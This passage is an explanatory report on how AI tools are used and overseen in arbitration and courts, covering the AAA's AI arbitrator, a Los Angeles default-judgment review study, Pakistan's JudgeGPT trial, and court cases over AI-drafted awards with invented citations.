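The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator gives people several chances to correct it. The Association built it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, added expert-labelled examples, and adjusted it after feedback from construction lawyers and arbitrators. The steps below come mainly from the Association's own guide, *AI Arbitrator*.

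1. **Consent.** Both parties must agree to use the system. Otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. **Submissions.** The claimant files a claim, and the respondent has ten business days to answer. The parties then take turns to file their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten days for each filing.
3. **Party check.** The system summarises each party's claims and exhibits, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties can comment on it for the arbitrator.
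4. **Human confirmation.** A human arbitrator, to whom either party may object, reads the summaries and comments and edits the list of issues.
5. **Draft award.** The system analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award.
6. **Revision and signature.** The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs and issues the award.

*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association's launch notice, calls the parties "the first level of human oversight". They are well suited to checking the system's summary, because they know the facts and stand to lose money if it is wrong. A builder can correct the wrong date on an invoice in step 3, for example. But the parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch a later misreading of the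 payment clause.

By the time the arbitrator sees the proposed result, they have already read the system's summaries, list of issues and analysis. The arbitrator can correct the system at each of these steps, but each step also presents the case in the system's terms. Showing the analysis to the parties would add readers with a strong motive to find faults. It would also let the loser argue the case again, which would use up some of the time saved.

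The party check also fails when a party drops out. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a monthly update, reports that the platform has flagged missing submissions for the arbitrator since January 2026. The flag warns the arbitrator that the file is one-sided, but nobody is left to correct the summary of the absent party's case.

A Canadian service has fewer checks. ADR Chambers (2026) launched aiADR in August for small disputes. Its software makes findings and reaches a decision, then a human arbitrator checks that the reasoning is sound. It is unclear how much of the file the arbitrator reads. Both services are at level 3, but the American arbitrator helps shape the draft, while the Canadian one sees it only when it is finished.

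### Eligible cases, fees and claimed savings

The AI arbitrator first took documents-only construction disputes between two parties. *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (National Law Review, May 2026) gave the limit as $25,000 per claim and listed disputes between medical providers and insurers as the next planned step. The Association has since opened the service to other two-party commercial disputes that need no witnesses. An article on Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' commentary, puts the fee at $2,500 for a claim and another $2,500 for a counterclaim, including the human arbitrator's pay. The claim fee is a tenth of a $25,000 claim and a quarter of a $10,000 one.

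The Association says the system cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. These figures don't come from completed cases. Akin Gump reported much the same savings in February 2026 as the result of trials, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says the system had still not produced an award in March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The Association also projected an award in 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be 40 to 50 per cent faster, about twice the time saving it claims elsewhere.

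The guide gives no figures for how often arbitrators change the drafts, how long they spend on each one or how many errors they catch, so a company choosing the service cannot tell whether its arbitrators resemble those in the second or third row of the table above. The Mondaq article adds that the Association had given no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the file, and raises the question of what will happen to that review once a high volume of cases becomes routine.

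Companies that arbitrate often may also learn to word their arguments to suit the AI system. In March 2026 the Association announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to give one party a non-binding result for a construction dispute. A contractor could run its case through the simulator, reword its arguments and try again before filing. A reviewing arbitrator would need to check the evidence to notice that the wording, and not the merits, had produced a favourable draft.

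### What four minutes of review missed

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County shows how badly review can go when people are short of time, even without a machine. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the court's judges and research attorneys on debt claims. Court staff check up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in these claims each year. Only 6 per cent of defendants in debt cases respond, so in most files the staff are the only people looking for mistakes.

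The attorneys spend an estimated four minutes or so on each case, based on the weekly caseload and the hours available. In that time they must check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds per page.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that debt buyers (companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders) had filed in 2023 and 2024. The court had granted default judgment in all of them.

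| What the audit found | Share of the 188 judgments |
|---|---|
| Major defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late | 4% |
| Inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount | 10% |
| Errors that the creditor should have corrected first | 32% |

If the 4 per cent holds across the caseload, the court grants over a thousand judgments a year that it should refuse. However, the figure rests on only seven or eight cases, and the assessors were law students. Three of them assessed each case using guidelines written with the court, and the majority view counted. Before the vote, agreement between students ranged from 88 to 100 per cent, depending on the requirement.

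One part of the audit gives a rough estimate of how often the court's own staff caught defective requests. In a random sample of requests for judgment, six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, and the court rejected none of them. With only six such requests, the true catch rate could be as high as about 40 per cent, but the staff were clearly missing many of the most seriously defective requests.

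### Giving the reviewer evidence to check

To help the staff, Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced. This is the Los Angeles tool whose early results appeared in Ferrari and colleagues' article. The assistant handles each requirement separately:

1. It converts the court papers into text and retrieves the 4 or 10 pages most relevant to the requirement.
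2. GPT-4.1 picks out the quotations and tables that bear on it.
3. Ordinary software searches for each quotation in the original papers and replaces the model's version with the exact text. It discards any quotation that it can't find.
4. GPT-4.1 marks the requirement as satisfied or not and gives a short explanation, with links to the highlighted passages.

The third step prevents the model from inventing evidence, but it cannot ensure that the quotation is the right one or that retrieval found every relevant page. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, and that explanations people can check against evidence can reduce this problem.

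The researchers then tested the assistant with 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes per case, and both groups answered the same checklist of questions.

Students with the assistant were right on about 94 per cent of the requirements, compared with about 88 per cent for those without it. Worledge and colleagues report a 6.0 per cent gain relative to the unaided score, which is a difference of 5.3 percentage points. The aided students also spent about 13 seconds, or 26 per cent, less time on each requirement.

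| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
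| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The accuracy gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. All three requirements involve searching several pages for one fact, and a reviewer can check a highlighted date much faster than they can find it. Tracing who has owned a debt takes more reasoning, and the assistant saved less time there. A court designing a review screen should therefore break the case into narrow questions whose answers a person can verify from a passage or a table, rather than ask whether the draft as a whole looks right.

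### How much the students added to the assistant

The comparison with the assistant alone matters more for automation because it shows what the people contributed. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93 per cent of the time and the students who used it about 94 per cent. That is roughly 73 errors per 1,000 checks without a reviewer and 63 with one, a difference that is not statistically significant. The students with the assistant scored two points lower than the assistant alone on whether the amount requested matched the original claim.

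The students caught most of the assistant's 73 errors, so they were not rubber-stamping its recommendations. That should have left fewer than 37 errors, but their final decisions contained about 63. At least 26 of these must have been new errors, which the students made by rejecting correct recommendations. They did this to about 3 per cent of the correct recommendations, which cancelled most of the gain from catching errors.

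The students who used the assistant also showed automation bias. For each requirement, Worledge and colleagues compared the two groups of students on the cases that the assistant got wrong. The unaided students generally got slightly more of these cases right, so some of the aided students accepted mistakes that they would probably have avoided alone. The effect involved only a few cases per requirement, and the assistant's correct recommendations more than made up for it.

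Average accuracy also doesn't show which errors the reviewers caught. In reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, unaided students rejected 8 of 11 and aided students 9 of 11. In reviews of cases where the court should have reduced the amount, unaided students caught 11 of 18 and aided students 17 of 18. Worledge and colleagues say that this second gain comes from one or two cases, so several students must have reviewed the same files. Much of the improvement in overall accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Even so, only 57 per cent of the files that aided students marked as failing the last-payment requirement actually failed it, compared with 41 per cent for unaided students.

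A wrong judgment can hurt a debtor far more than a delay hurts a lender, so a court should count missed defects and false alarms separately when it evaluates its reviewers.

### Time and checklists may matter more than the assistant

Unaided students rejected 8 of the 11 worst cases, while the court had rejected none of the six in its sample. With the assistant, students rejected only one more. The comparison with the court is rough, because the people and cases were different and the students knew that researchers would check their work. But the students also had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit list of questions, which the court's standard procedure lacked, and these probably explain a large part of the gap.

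Giving each of 30,000 cases six more minutes would also be fairly cheap, since it would take 3,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time attorneys. A court that has no budget for software, or no confidence in it, could start by adding this time. The assistant's advantage is that it makes the extra care affordable as the caseload grows. Students using it took about four minutes for the seven requirements, close to what the court's attorneys spend now.

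The trial lasted one evening, and the students were new to the work. Experienced staff may notice a bad recommendation faster, but after months of mostly correct recommendations they may stop opening the highlighted pages. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court that could detect this.

They also tested whether the assistant treated defendants differently according to their names. They replaced the defendant's name throughout 155 case files with names that people associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men, and ran each file eight times. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. The assistant checks facts such as dates and amounts, which leaves little room for a name to affect the result. But the test changed only names, and addresses and spending records can also indicate race or income. It also didn't measure whether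 human reviewers overrode the assistant's recommendations more often for some defendants than for others.

### A national trial with judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, the assistant for Pakistani judges, in a much larger experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built the assistant with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search finds the ten most relevant passages in a collection of 129,235 judgments and statutes, and the model answers with footnotes that the judge can open.

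Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. The first group was by far the largest because the Academy wanted as many judges as possible to have the tool and the training.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Prompts sent, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 212 more |
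| Access only | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 25 more |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | None |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting. It taught them to check the model's answers against the sources and warned them about invented citations. Judges who took the course logged in about 56 times on average, compared with about ten times for those who had access but not the course. The gap was still growing after 40 weeks.

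Training also changed how the judges used the tool. Across all users, the most common tasks were legal research, improving text and generating text. Judges with targeted training used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent. The course had warned that such questions are especially likely to produce invented answers, and those answers also take the longest to check.

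Nearly 60 per cent of all prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to work out the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. Automation bias could do the most harm in this last group, but the trial did not measure how often judges corrected the model's answers to those prompts.

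### The 6.3 per cent gain

Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the median district, where they had trained about 20 per cent of the judges, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than a district where they had trained none. That gain is 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,200 cases. At the 25th percentile, with about 7 per cent of judges trained, the gain was 616 cases.

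This result comes from relating each district's change in resolved cases to the share of its judges who received targeted training in the spring of 2024. The researchers did not compare the three groups because Pakistan's records count cases by district, not by judge, and end in December 2024, before the control and access-only groups started their courses in February 2025. The share of judges trained depends partly on how many in the district had volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. But districts with high and low shares showed little difference in trend before 2024, which makes this less likely.

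The size of the gain is harder to accept. If a fifth of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3 per cent gain, each of them must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases. The average judge in the trial decides 115 cases a month, so that would be more than 430 extra cases a year. But trained judges had each sent only a little over 200 prompts after 40 weeks, so each prompt would have to account for more than one extra resolved case. Using JudgeGPT to explain legal concepts and tidy prose probably didn't produce a gain that large.

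Some of the gain may come from the course itself. Judges who completed it earned a certificate from a Swiss university and the Academy, and the most engaged 1 per cent could expect an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. But trained judges did not report longer hours or heavier workloads. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that the tool saves $38.50 for every dollar spent, but that holds only if the tool caused the whole increase.

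### What appeal rates cannot show

Appeals fell slightly in the districts with more trained judges, by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases from an average of 19.4. Mehmood and colleagues infer that the extra speed did not reduce quality. The fall is evidence against the fear that hurried judges would provoke a wave of challenges, but it is much weaker evidence about whether their decisions were right.

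The records cover only appeals within the district courts, and about 98 per cent of the resolved cases had none. Review by the High Courts comes later, and Mehmood and colleagues say it may take years before they can measure how many decisions the higher courts reverse. If one wrongly decided case in fifty led to an appeal, ten extra wrong decisions per 1,000 would add only 0.2 appeals, about the margin of error in the Pakistani estimate. The appeal rate can also fall if the extra cases are easy ones that nobody would have contested.

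The problem is worst for default judgments. The Los Angeles court could grant a thousand defective ones a year and still have a low appeal rate, because debtors who never answered the claim are unlikely to appeal.

Mehmood and colleagues also examined the written judgments. Judgments by trained judges contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, but they were not longer or harder to read. GPT-5-mini compared each judge's earlier and later judgments and chose the later ones 59 per cent of the time for trained judges and 42 per cent for the control group. In a separate check, two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The difference between the groups is only weakly significant, and a stricter test did not rule out an effect of zero. A GPT model may also favour prose that another GPT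 model helped to write. A well-written judgment can still reach the wrong result, as the ratings of GPT-5.4's Strasbourg reasoning showed.

### Recording the reviewer's own view first

Nathan Hochman objected to the Los Angeles pilot on the grounds that a draft influences a judge who has not yet formed a view. An obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. Neither the Los Angeles trial nor the Pakistan trial tested this. In Los Angeles the recommendation appeared next to the question, and in Pakistan the judges chose when to consult the tool.

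The Los Angeles results give indirect evidence both for and against having reviewers write down a first answer before they see the system's recommendation. Unaided students got some checks right where aided students copied the assistant's mistake, and writing down a first answer might have preserved those correct judgements. But unaided students were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. Reviewers who commit to a wrong answer may defend it against a correct recommendation and so spoil a larger share of good drafts.

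Recording a first view also takes time. Unaided students needed about 49 seconds per requirement, and aided students about 37. A reviewer who answers alone and then reads the recommendation will need at least 49 seconds, so doing this for every file would cancel the time saved. A court could instead require a first view for a random tenth of files and for types of case where a mistake does serious harm.

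The reviewers' first answers on that random tenth also supply the numbers for the arithmetic at the start of this section. Where the reviewer's first answer, the draft and the final decision all agree, the court can check a small sample of the files. Where they differ, a second lawyer decides the file without knowing who gave which answer. The court can then count how many wrong drafts the reviewers corrected and how many correct ones they made wrong.

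A court could test the remedy by randomly assigning files to two groups, with reviewers in one group recording a view before they see the draft and those in the other seeing it straight away. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent would take about 95 wrong drafts in each group. If 8 per cent of drafts are wrong, each group would need about 1,200 files. That would take a few weeks in a court as large as Los Angeles's but more than a year in a small tribunal.

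A small tribunal can instead plant drafts with known errors among the real ones, as long as a supervisor removes them before they reach the parties. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60 per cent, give or take 14 points. The planted errors must resemble the machine's real ones, such as a last payment taken from the wrong account statement, because reviewers spot crude mistakes more easily. Repeating the exercise every few months would show whether the catch rate falls as the work becomes routine.

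## Keeping a person accountable for the decision

When a judge hears a claim and writes the ruling alone, the same person makes the decision, must explain it, and faces the appeal or disciplinary complaint if it is wrong. As machines do more of the work, these three roles no longer all fall to one person.

| Level | Who made the decision | Who must explain it | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
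| 2: a person decides with machine research | The person, though the research may have steered them | The person, in their own words | The person |
| 3: a machine drafts and a person signs | The person, if they really reviewed the draft | The person, using reasons that the machine wrote | The person in name, but the institution chose the tool and set the workload |
| 4: a machine decides and a person samples or hears appeals | The machine, except in cases that a person reopens | The institution, from its rules and logs | The institution, since no individual read the file |
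| 5: a machine decides finally | The machine | Nobody, beyond the text that the software produces | Whoever the law or the contract names, and otherwise nobody |

Level 3 is the hardest to judge from outside, because the signature looks the same whether the review was careful or careless. The main legal tool here is non-delegation, the rule that an appointed decision-maker must personally make the decision. Lawyers developed it for people who passed their work to others, and courts have only begun to apply it to software.

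### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

The leading case is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), decided on 22 April. Centre de Santé Osman, a company that houses adults who need care, signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman sought payment of an estimated C$1,225,000 for the time in between.

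The health authority, now part of Santé Québec, gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Under a national agreement, a written notice of disagreement was due within 90 days, and the deadline could be extended only if both sides consented in writing. ARIHQ, the association that represents homes like Osman's, sent the notice on 1 August 2024, about two and a half years late. The case went to Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. He heard the parties for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August because the notice was late.

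Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. They argued first that Quebec's civil code forbids contracts from changing the limitation period, which is three years for a claim like this one. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument because a court can't annul an award for an arbitrator's error of law, and because a duty to give notice before claiming is not a limitation period. In 2012 the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar 120-day clause in a construction contract.

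They also argued that Jeanniot had handed part of the decision to generative AI. His own reasoning relied on five references. Nobody could find the first, an article attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. Three were court decisions whose citation numbers led to unrelated cases. The last was an arbitral award that SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed does not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a time limit in the Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited the award on a time limit in a contract.

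The health authority replied that without expert evidence the court should not conclude that he had used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. The authority also cited cases in which the Federal Court had refused to overturn immigration decisions involving Chinook, software that Canadian officers use to view applications. But in those cases the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision.

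Article 646 of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court annul an arbitration award for a significant breach of the applicable procedure. The court weighs how far the breach damaged the integrity of the process and affected the award. Sheehan reasoned that parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and judgement, and that the arbitrator must keep the deliberations secret. He also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people often realize a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Research assistants and clerks may help as long as the arbitrator stays responsible for the drafting. Since every legal source behind the award was fictitious, Sheehan found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

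Sheehan added that an award with wrong references, or one drafted with AI, does not automatically fail. The outcome might differ if the arbitrator had used AI very little or on a less important point. A court hearing an appeal can consider whether the decision was correct, so it might also uphold the award despite the breach.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* says this is apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. The ground for setting it aside closely matches one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitral awards, so courts elsewhere may follow the reasoning.

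Jeanniot's conclusion was legally defensible, and a real Court of Appeal decision would have supported it, but Osman and ARIHQ won because they had not received the judgement of the person they chose. The failure mostly hurt the parties. They had to start again with someone new more than eight months after the award, and the health authority lost an award that might have survived if the arbitrator had looked up his sources. Sheehan's order contains no penalty for the arbitrator.

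### If the citations had been real

The invented references proved that nobody had checked the award, but the claim that a machine had made the decision is an inference. Jeanniot could have reached his conclusion at the hearing and then asked a model to find support for it, much as some Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT to write up decisions they had already made. This would probably have mattered little to Sheehan, who regarded the reasoning as part of the decision. But a court that separates the result from the reasons could see such a case as careless drafting.

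With five genuine citations, the claimants would have had almost nothing to show him. Software can already check whether a citation exists, as the Los Angeles assistant does with quotations from a file, so invented authorities will probably become rarer even if delegation does not. A challenger would then have to look for other traces:

- statements of fact that appear nowhere in the evidence;
- answers to arguments that neither party made, or silence on one that both made;
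- an award finished faster than anyone could have read the file;
- drafts, prompts and account logs.

Only the logs come close to direct proof, and the arbitrator holds them. Sheehan used the secrecy of deliberations as an argument against delegation, but that secrecy would also give the arbitrator a reason to withhold the logs.

### LaPaglia v Valve

An American case shows how little the indirect traces prove. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Valve's platform, Steam, and claimed that Valve's monopoly had made him overpay by about $3,267. An arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association heard his claim with those of 22 other customers over ten days and ruled for Valve in January 2025. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court to annul the award. He gave two ordinary grounds, that the arbitrator had merged the claims without his consent and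 had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. His third ground was that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

His evidence for the third ground was circumstantial. The arbitrator had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, with Christmas in between. The award contained uncited statements that were not in the record, including one about horror elements in the game Roblox and one that Sony and Microsoft had partnered on cloud gaming "just last year". A law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

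The ChatGPT answer is not evidence, because a model has no record of what it wrote for other users, and people also write awkward, repetitive paragraphs. A person in a hurry could also explain the timing. The Roblox statement may be true, because users of the platform make their own games and some are horror games. The Sony remark is more suspicious, because the two companies announced that partnership in 2019, so "just last year" looks like text from an old source. A model could have written it, but so could a person copying from an old article.

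The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, called the AI claim "iffy" and reported that Valve's lawyers replied that LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration had recently been in trouble with another arbitrator over a brief full of AI-invented citations. They also said that the petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

No court weighed any of this. In December 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) for lack of jurisdiction. The federal arbitration statute alone doesn't let federal courts hear such a challenge. A dispute between citizens of different states qualifies only if it involves more than $75,000, and under a 2022 Supreme Court ruling the judge could decide jurisdiction only from the request to annul, which concerned an award of zero dollars. Even in the arbitration,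 LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800 in damages. Valve told the court that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award.

The same limit would keep most challenges to small automated awards out of federal court, including awards from the Association's AI arbitrator, which began by handling claims of up to $25,000. State courts could still hear these challenges. An American court also seems unlikely to follow Quebec. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), notes that judges generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning and doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to annul an award. Amy Schmitz, another law professor, points out that the 1925 statute requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Parties who agreed to a machine-only award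 might therefore be bound by it, though she calls its enforceability questionable if no human signs it.

### What the rules for arbitrators and judges require

Most of the rules require a person to decide, but they differ on what that person must do to show that they did. The American Arbitration Association's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgement, check a tool's output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they used. By February 2026, JAMS, a competing American provider, had issued guidelines only for disputes about AI systems. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges from delegating decisions to any assistant or computer program, however capable.

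California's legislature went further with SB 574, which would forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, as quoted in Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*. If a tool can't cite sources that the arbitrator can verify independently, the arbitrator may not assume that such sources exist, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)*. That rule would have applied to the Quebec award. Both houses passed the bill in August 2026, and it was with the governor on 3 September, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026).

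Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), a law firm's note on an early version of the bill, concluded that the bill would keep the Association's AI arbitrator out of California cases. This is plausible because that system analyses the issues before the human arbitrator does. The Association answers that the arbitrator who reviews, edits and signs the award remains responsible for it. The same award could therefore satisfy the Association's rule and break California's. Horton thinks federal law might override a complete state ban on AI in arbitration.

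India's Supreme Court published 57 draft regulations on the use of AI in courts on 3 June 2026. As Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* describes them, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and accountability rests "exclusively" on the human decision-maker. The disclosure rule covers only AI-generated material that someone submits as evidence. A month later, the same court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on invented material "as if it were a precedent".

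The two Indian lawyers who wrote the blog complain that arbitration guidelines define only in general terms where assistance ends and adjudication begins. They would let a tribunal use AI to draft a timetable or a chronology of undisputed facts, but they find summaries of the parties' arguments harder to classify. In a 2025 survey they cite, 66 per cent of respondents supported AI summaries. Their hesitation makes sense, because a summary that omits an argument may determine the outcome before the arbitrator starts thinking about the case. A rule that only requires the arbitrator to make the final choice would still allow such a summary.

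### How US federal judges use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) report a survey of what judges do in practice. In December 2025 they sent it to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the trial, bankruptcy and appeal courts, and 112 replied.

| Judges' own use at work | Share |
|---|---|
| Have used at least one AI tool | just over 60% |
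| Use one weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Use AI for legal research | 30.0% |
| Use it to review documents | 15.5% |
| Use it to inform decisions | 4.5% |
| Use it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Use it to make decisions | 1.8% |

Most of this is level 2. The last two figures represent two judges each, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about 6 per cent. The response rate was 22 per cent, and the judges who answered may differ from those who didn't. A judge who lets a model decide also has a good reason not to say so. Fifteen judges gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they had used a tool and then saying a few questions later that they did not use AI in their work.

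The results on staff matter more for accountability. Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, though some wrote that they did not know, and Jaitley and colleagues think the judges probably still underestimate it. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibit AI in chambers, and about a quarter have no official policy. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. A judge who signs such an order takes responsibility for work whose origin they may not know. One judge in the survey treats citing an invented case as a firing offence, which would put the heaviest penalty on the clerk.

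Courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, use a language model far more systematically. According to *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they use it at 85 steps of their procedure, in almost all civil and commercial cases, and it remains unclear who is responsible for the results.

### A record for each decision

In the Chinook cases, the government could show that an officer had decided, which suggests how to resolve disputes about delegation. A court or arbitration body can produce the same kind of evidence if its software records the work as it happens. The example below is for an invented debt claim at level 3.

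| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact version name, the settings and the standing instructions | Which other cases a fault may have affected |
| Inputs | The 55-page file and every question the reviewer typed | Whether the reviewer asked for a summary or for the answer |
| Draft | An unaltered copy: judgment for $4,200 | What the machine proposed |
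| Reviewer's changes | Reduced to $3,900, because the draft missed a payment in March | That somebody compared the draft with the evidence |
| Time spent | 14 minutes, with 31 pages opened | Whether the reviewer could have read the relevant parts |
| Signature | Name, date and the sentence "I checked the evidence on each disputed point and reach this result myself" | Who answers for the decision |

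The record must contain the draft itself, because suppliers withdraw old models and the same question can produce a different answer the next day. The reviewer's questions are the best evidence of how much of the decision they delegated. "List the payments in exhibit 4" is a request for research, whereas "who should win, and why?" is a request for the decision. If the reviewer noted a view before seeing the draft, the record should include that note too.

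Review time is weaker evidence, because a reviewer can leave a document open without reading it. A very short time, such as 40 seconds for 55 pages, shows that the review was inadequate, but a long time doesn't show that it was careful. An unchanged draft is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have agreed with it or never checked it, so the institution still needs planted errors or blind second reviews.

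Reviewers may object that such a log exposes their deliberations and lets managers watch them. The institution can answer most of this objection by sealing the record and opening it only on a court's order, after a party has pointed to something specific, such as a cited authority that does not exist. Its own auditors can use a random sample with names removed. The parties should be told from the start that the record exists and which model the tribunal used, so that they know what to ask for. In Quebec, parties have three months to seek annulment, but the institution should keep the records for several years because a fault in a model may be discovered long after the first case it affected.

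### Who is liable

Annulling an award gives the parties a new decision but doesn't compensate them for the wasted time and fees. Three bodies could in principle compensate them, and each controls a different part of the process.

| Who | What they control | Where a wronged party stands | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge or arbitrator who signs | Whether to read, change or refuse the draft | Can seek an appeal or annulment and complain to a disciplinary body; can rarely claim damages, because the law usually gives judges and arbitrators broad immunity | Whether signing an unchecked draft is bad enough to lift the immunity |
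| The court or arbitration body | The choice of tool, the workload, training and audits | May have a claim against the state for a court's error, or for a refund of an arbitration body's fees, depending on national law and the contract | Whether an arbitration body's immunity covers software that it built itself |
| The supplier | The model, its updates and the disclosure of known faults | Usually has no contract with the supplier; the institution does | Whether the party can sue the supplier directly |

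Quebec's code, for example, protects arbitrators from lawsuits unless they acted in bad faith or committed an intentional or gross fault. Citing five authorities without looking up any of them might qualify as gross fault, but the claimants asked Sheehan only to annul the award. The California bill makes arbitrators responsible for all aspects of an award, whatever tools they used, but Reed Smith found that it named no penalty for them. Without a penalty, that responsibility has little effect beyond the loss of reputation.

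The American Arbitration Association appears in two rows of the table because it appoints the arbitrator and also helped build the AI arbitrator. American courts generally extend an arbitrator's immunity to the body that administers the case, but they did so when that body's work was clerical, such as appointing people and collecting fees. Software that proposes the outcome is a different kind of service, and the courts do not appear to have decided whether the immunity covers it. Until they do, a company agreeing to such a system should look for a clause specifying who refunds the fees if a court annuls the award because of the software.

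### Signing without control

India's draft rules and the California bill both concentrate responsibility on the person who signs. Reviewers who know they will answer for a mistake have a reason to look for it, and a party knows whom to name in a complaint. This approach works only if the reviewer could have prevented the mistake.

If a model drafted the Los Angeles default judgments and the attorneys still had only four minutes for each file, a rule that held only the attorney responsible would punish an attorney for missing a defect on page 48. It would not punish the managers who set the pace or the supplier whose model missed the same defect. In China, a judge who rejects a recommendation from FaXin also risks a worse performance review.

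To check whether its signatories have control, an institution can ask whether they have time to read the evidence, can see the sources behind the draft, can reject it without a penalty, and sometimes do reject one. If they lack control, responsibility should be divided according to who had it. The institution should answer for mistakes that its workload made likely, and the supplier for faults that it knew about or introduced in an update without warning. The person who signs should answer for what they could have caught in the time they had, such as five invented citations when they had an hour to check them.

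Giving people real control costs money. Spending 20 minutes on each of 30,000 files a year would take 10,000 hours, the work of roughly six full-time attorneys. A court that will not pay for this would do better to issue the rulings in its own name, as Latvia does with an electronic seal and no judge's signature. The debtor then has no reason to think a judge looked at the case, and the court can't blame an employee for a decision the employee never made.

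## Preserving notice, hearing, reasons and appeal

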